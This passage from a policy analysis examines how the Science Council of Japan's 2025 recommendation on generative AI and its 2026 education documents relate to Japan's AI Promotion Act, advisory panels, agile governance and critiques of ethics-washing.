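The committee expected its technical account to become outdated, and parts of it have. The committee attributed progress mainly to larger models and more training data, warned that web text was running out, and doubted whether artificial data would help. Developers have since made much of their progress by training models to reason before answering, and they now routinely train models on artificial data.

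The committee also treated AI that does research by itself as a future challenge, although early versions existed while it was writing. It cited Chris Lu and colleagues' *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes a system that generates ideas for machine-learning research, runs the experiments and writes the papers.

The committee's advice on explaining AI also looks weaker now. One method it described was to have a model show its reasoning. But this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, so it explains the answer less reliably than the committee implied.

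### Education, and the documents of 2026

The committee wanted retraining for the whole population and more specialists who understand AI, supercomputers and networks together. It said training should aim to reduce regional gaps, because such specialists are concentrated in cities. It also wanted scientists to learn to question AI's answers.

For schools and universities, the committee called for careful debate about dependence on AI, cheating and weaker ties between students and teachers. But it had already concluded that education should assume students use AI, and that Japan should replace its "somewhat defensive" policy with an active one. The new curriculum would teach students to use AI critically, solve problems and create things, with attention to ethics throughout. Schools would revise it continually.

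Three documents from 2026, all issued in the names of subcommittees, develop these ideas further. The Council's list of documents up to 28 August 2026 includes no other new titles about AI.

The opinion *Transforming the Development of Management Leaders and Management Professionals* (2026), published on 11 May, starts from the principle that humans keep final responsibility for decisions made with AI. Managers should therefore learn how AI works, along with ethical judgement, empathy and how to coordinate people from different fields. The subcommittee wanted common guidelines for management courses. It also wanted professional qualifications, including those in accounting and law, to test judgement and experience more than knowledge. This emphasis makes sense if AI can supply the knowledge, but judgement is much harder to test fairly.

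A day later the Informatics Education Subcommittee published the second edition of its *Guidelines for Designing Informatics Education* (2026), which sets out what students should learn from primary school to university. It has a new category for AI and also includes AI in other subjects. Under the guidelines, lower secondary pupils use AI to organise ideas and help write programs, upper secondary pupils use it to find errors in code, and university students learn how large language models solve problems.

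The subcommittee cited the 2025 recommendation but chose not to use the term "generative AI", treating the subject as part of AI in general. This may help the guidelines last. But the first edition dates from 2020, and a revision every six years is much less frequent than the continual updating the recommendation called for.

The third document, *Towards Further Promoting the Use of Education Data*, is an opinion dated 30 July 2026 that reviews a 2020 recommendation on learning data. Nearly all schools now have a device for each pupil, but only 15 per cent of local authorities use dashboards to analyse the data. Companies often keep the data in their own systems, and Japan still lacks common standards.

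The 2020 recommendation had ruled out linking records between institutions, but the subcommittee now wanted to link a person's records from nursery school to adult life. It also suggested considering medical, police and welfare records to find children in trouble sooner. As safeguards, it opposed central state control of learners' identities and a monopoly by any company, and it wanted to limit the use of data such as pupils' gaze and speech to cautious research for now. But the rules for protecting privacy over a lifetime do not yet exist, as the subcommittee acknowledged, and without them the case for linking so many records is weak.

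## How the recommendations relate to Japan's AI law and policy

The Council published its recommendation on generative AI within months of the AI Promotion Act, and the two agree on several points. But the government had settled those points before the Council published, and the Act includes none of the Council's more original proposals. The Council followed the economy ministry on agile governance. Otherwise it mostly worked in parallel with the government, and there is no sign that it shaped the law.

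### Other advisers and their access

The Cabinet Office set up the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, in May 2023, after ChatGPT had made people in Japan more aware of AI's risks. The panel could direct ministries as well as advise them. According to Ichikawa (2025) in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, it told the communications and economy ministries in June 2023 to merge their AI guidelines. The ministries published the merged guidelines in April 2024.

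Its successor, the AI Strategy Expert Panel, advises on the government's AI basic plans. Officials write its discussion papers, and a timetable shows which plan its work will inform. Industry representatives sit on the panel. Yosuke Okada, for example, is chief executive of ABEJA, an AI company that sells a single platform for data storage, AI operation and monitoring. On 26 October 2026, he proposed that companies manage all three on one platform, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Government's AI Strategy Panel Presents a Draft Picture of "AX" in 2030* (2026).

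The Cabinet Office coordinates AI policy but has few specialists of its own, so it borrows officials from the two ministries for short periods. People who know the ministries' guidelines therefore help write the national strategy.

The governing Liberal Democratic Party has published white papers on AI since spring 2023. Its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) presents the AI Promotion Act as the result of the party's own proposals, which is only partly right. In February 2024 the party's AI project team outlined a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the government, but the Act contains no such duty.

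The Science Council also had regular access to general science policymaking, but this did not give it a seat on either AI panel. Its president was an ex officio member of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, according to the Science Council's activity report for February 2022. In July 2026 that body's expert members met three times, and Mitsuishi also met a cabinet minister, Kimi Onoda.

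The Engineering Academy of Japan, which has no legal mandate, reached legislators before the Science Council did. It began meeting members of the governing parties in December 2020. According to its review of the project (2024), legislators and scientists' organisations had no organised forum before then. On 6 June 2023 the academy presented a year's work on AI, including generative AI, to seven members of the Diet, according to the news article *Scientists' Groups Press On with Debate on Using AI* (2023). The Council's recommendation came out 20 months later.

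### The recommendation beside the Act

The main events were these:

- 26 December 2024: the AI Strategy Council adopts an interim report by a study panel, and Prime Minister Ishiba asks for a bill.
- 27 February 2025: the Council publishes its recommendation.
- By 28 February 2025: the cabinet approves the bill.
- 4 June 2025: parts of the Act take effect. The rest follows on 1 September.
- December 2025: the government adopts its first AI basic plan.
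- July 2026: a second basic plan replaces it.
- 26 October 2026: the expert panel receives plans for a working group on amending the Act.

At most one day passed between the recommendation and the cabinet's decision, so the recommendation cannot have affected the bill as the cabinet approved it. In principle, the Diet could still have used the recommendation.

| Point | Recommendation of February 2025 | AI Promotion Act |
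|---|---|---|
| National strategy | A national strategy for generative AI, with special support for open research | A basic plan for all AI, and a headquarters of all ministers under the prime minister |
| Transparency | Developers open up their training data and methods; companies report how they handle risks | A general principle and guidelines |
| Incident investigation | Inquiries into causes, designed to make companies cooperate | The state studies cases and gives guidance and advice |
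| Redress for victims | Quick and cheap compensation | Nothing specific |
| Penalties | Reduced or waived for companies that met a standard or cooperated | None |

The recommendations agree with Japan's AI policy on strategy and investigation, but the study panel had already taken the same positions. The Japan Times reported in December 2024 that the panel wanted a national strategy, stronger central coordination and government investigation of serious incidents. It also wanted a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information, and regulation only where companies could not be expected to act on their own. The Informatics Committee had written most of its draft before the panel reported, so it may have reached similar views independently. By the time it published, it could cite the panel's final text.

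The Diet was more wary than the Council of requiring disclosure. According to Keita Nakayama's *Trends and Essential Problems in Japanese Science and Technology Law and Policy on AI* (2025), an upper house committee attached a resolution to the bill in May 2025 that asked the government to protect companies' trade secrets when giving guidance and not to demand too much disclosure. It also told the government to consider regulation in proportion to risk if new dangers appeared that existing law could not handle.

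The Act calls for companies to make an effort to use AI and to cooperate with government measures, but it sets no penalty for refusing. The Council's leniency proposal would therefore have to reduce penalties under criminal law or other existing statutes.

The gap is widest on redress. Nakayama complains that the Act doesn't make clear whether the developer, provider or owner is responsible when AI injures someone. In the case of the defamed councillor, officials could study what happened and advise the companies, but she would still have to sue for redress.

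### The debate about amending the Act

The government may now go further, as the new working group will consider changes to existing law, including the Act. The group has seven members, including George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, and was due to meet for the first time on 28 October 2026. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, it will address the danger to people's lives if highly capable AI is misused or behaves unexpectedly.

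Officials also asked the expert panel what society should hand over to AI, who should be responsible for the results and who should respond when something goes wrong. The Council had raised similar questions in 2025. But anyone who wants AI to take over administrative and medical work has to ask these questions, so the similarity is weak evidence that the Council influenced the officials.

The government plans an interim summary for the end of 2026 and a full set of reforms around June 2027, together with a third basic plan. The Informatics Committee took about seven months from the start of writing to publication. A new recommendation begun in October 2026, when the Council became a corporation, would come too late for the interim summary, but at the same pace it could be published before June 2027.

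### Where the idea of agile governance came from

The economy ministry was promoting this approach well before the Council did. Ichikawa traces it to a 2021 ministry report, which suggested non-binding guidelines as part of "governance innovation", and to the guidelines that followed in January 2022. Hiroki Habuka, who presented this part of the Council's recommendation, had worked on governance innovation as a ministry official before he joined Kyoto University. The recommendation mentions his university post and his company but not his work at the ministry.

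The committee presented agile governance as an alternative to rules imposed by the state. But in its chapter on regulation, it wrote that Japan had so far avoided AI-specific laws and relied on non-binding guidelines. Its advice was therefore closer to a defence of existing policy than a proposal to change it, although the proposals on accidents, leniency and compensation were new.

Ichikawa also compared the share of sentences about governance in various AI strategies. It was 65 per cent in a European Union paper of 2020, 24 per cent in Britain's strategy of 2021 and 2.5 per cent in Japan's strategy of 2022. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the European paper was largely about regulation and Japan dealt with ethics in separate documents. Still, it suggests that little of the Japanese government's main plan dealt with governance before ChatGPT was released.

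### The search for direct effects

The Council's impact reports should be the best source on whether its recommendations affected policy. At a press briefing in November 2020, the Council reviewed 71 recommendations from its 23rd term (October 2014 to September 2017), for which committees had written 54 reports. Only a minority of the recommendations had affected policy within about a year. The committees explained that their advice was long-term or was not a priority for officials, and that the Council publicised it poorly and had weak links with ministries. Some admitted that they had not decided whom they were addressing. The robotics recommendation of 2020 had the same problem.

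Some of the evidence in these reports is good. For example, the education ministry added specialists in satellite Earth observation to its space committee after a recommendation on the subject. Other evidence is weak. One committee claimed an effect on fisheries policy mainly because a 2018 government reform contained similar ideas. Almost the same paragraph about fisheries appears as evidence for a recommendation on disasters, presumably because of a copying error.

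Nobody in government, the Diet or the press appears to have credited the Council with any part of the Act. Ichikawa's chronology of Japanese AI strategies, guidelines and institutions from 2015 to 2025 has no entry for the Council, though Ichikawa was writing only four months after the generative AI recommendation, and a later history might include it. Nakayama's analysis of the Act does not mention the Council either. The Council's July 2026 activity report lists no new impact reports on any subject, but its rules allow until February 2028 for one on the recommendation.

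The Council has also tried to reach the public. The writers' symposium of July 2025 took place after the Diet passed the Act. In August 2026 the Council and the science museum Miraikan planned an event where school and university students would discuss with researchers how to live with AI.

### The recommendation on the science and technology plan

The Science Council of Japan's *Recommendations for the 7th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan* (2024) had a better chance of influencing policy. The advice reached the government's science-policy body more than a year before the start of the plan, which sets science policy for five years from April 2026.

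The committee asked the government to keep AI research competitive, create a framework for using AI safely and make sure Japan's legal rules on AI work internationally. A separate item calls for more attention to ethical, legal and social issues in research generally. Sadao Kurohashi, who contributed to the document, had told its drafting subcommittee in July 2024 about the planned recommendation on generative AI. Kazuto Kato, now the Council's president, also contributed.

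It remains unproven that the plan took up the Council's advice on AI. Even a close match would prove little, because the AI Promotion Act had already made competitiveness, proper use and international cooperation government policy, and the Council's wording is so general that most plans would satisfy it. The Council's 2020 claim that its advice was reflected in the fifth plan, particularly in the chapter on strengthening basic research capacity, is similarly hard to prove.

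### Joint statements with foreign academies

The academies of the G7 countries prepare joint statements for each year's summit. These statements give the Council a second way to reach the prime minister, and some of their demands on AI are firmer than those the Council has made by itself.

*Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2019) calls on governments to spread AI's benefits widely and watch its effect on jobs. It asks for reliable data with a traceable origin and more research on AI that can explain its decisions. It also says that when AI makes a serious decision about someone, that person should receive enough information and be free to challenge the decision or refuse to follow it, as when a patient turns down a treatment proposed by AI. The twelve proposals of 2025 do not include this right.

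The academies also pointed out that a system that keeps learning while in use may gradually become biased, for example by race or gender, so its operators must monitor it constantly. They wanted open debate and international action through the United Nations on autonomous weapons, which the 2025 recommendation does not cover. They said that as long as countries had not agreed on a ban, a particular person should be legally accountable for the use of each weapon.

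The G7 academies issued another statement on AI and society in April 2024, which the committee mentioned in the introduction to its recommendation. The three statements in 2026 were instead about large satellite constellations, the Arctic, and brain and mental health, according to the Council's notice of 29 May 2026. The summit host's academy leads the choice of subjects, so in most years the Council cannot count on AI being included.

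Mitsuishi and a vice-president gave the 2026 statements to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on 12 June. The Council's notice of 26 June 2026 reports that Takaichi called the subjects important and said she hoped the Council would help to solve such problems. These remarks did not commit the government to any action.

### Does Japanese AI ethics serve the government's vision?

Some scholars doubt that official AI ethics in Japan restrains anyone. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023) argues that it amounts to "ethics-washing", with principles that make the government's Society 5.0 policy look responsible without changing it. Society 5.0 is a vision of a future in which digital technology solves social problems.

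The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body for AI researchers, put a female robot holding a broom on the cover of its journal, and critics called the picture sexist. The society set up an ethics committee, but the guidelines it published in 2017 did not mention sexism. Its chair assured members that the guidelines would not be put into practice immediately.

Government panels wrote several sets of principles between 2017 and 2019, largely by combining foreign ones. One participant said in an interview that the wording stayed abstract so that computer scientists and lawyers could agree. The 2019 principles describe how society must change to become "AI-ready". On this reading, the ELSI approach encourages people to add ethics after the main decisions about a technology, and so leaves existing inequality in place. The evidence consists of official documents and interviews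 with three committee members. It is strong on how officials wrote the principles but covers less of what companies did with them.

The best reply comes from Ichikawa's account of Japanese policy, in which general guidelines are only part of the system. Where AI can directly injure people, as in driving and medicine, Japan discusses binding rules and has changed some of them. Most Japanese companies also follow government guidelines even when the law doesn't require it, although Ichikawa concedes that small firms often do not hear of them and that malicious users ignore them. This is a reasonable answer on physical safety, but it does not address discrimination, which can occur in hiring or lending without involving any safety regulator.

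The criticism partly applies to the Council's texts. The 2020 robotics recommendation, like the AI society's guidelines, treated public concern largely as a communication problem. In 2025 the Informatics Committee wrote that failing to understand and use technologies such as generative AI was a risk to the nation. It also described the Japanese as feeling close to AI and robots and having relatively little resistance to living with them. This description makes adoption look natural and gives little information about people who object. The twelve proposals use the term ELSI only in connection with the school and university curriculum.

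"Ethics-washing" is nevertheless too strong a word for the Council's work. The automated driving committee wanted ethical guidelines to come before vehicle design, and the compensation scheme the Council proposed in 2025 goes beyond what the government put into law. The Council shared the government's goal of a society that uses AI widely, but asked for more protection.
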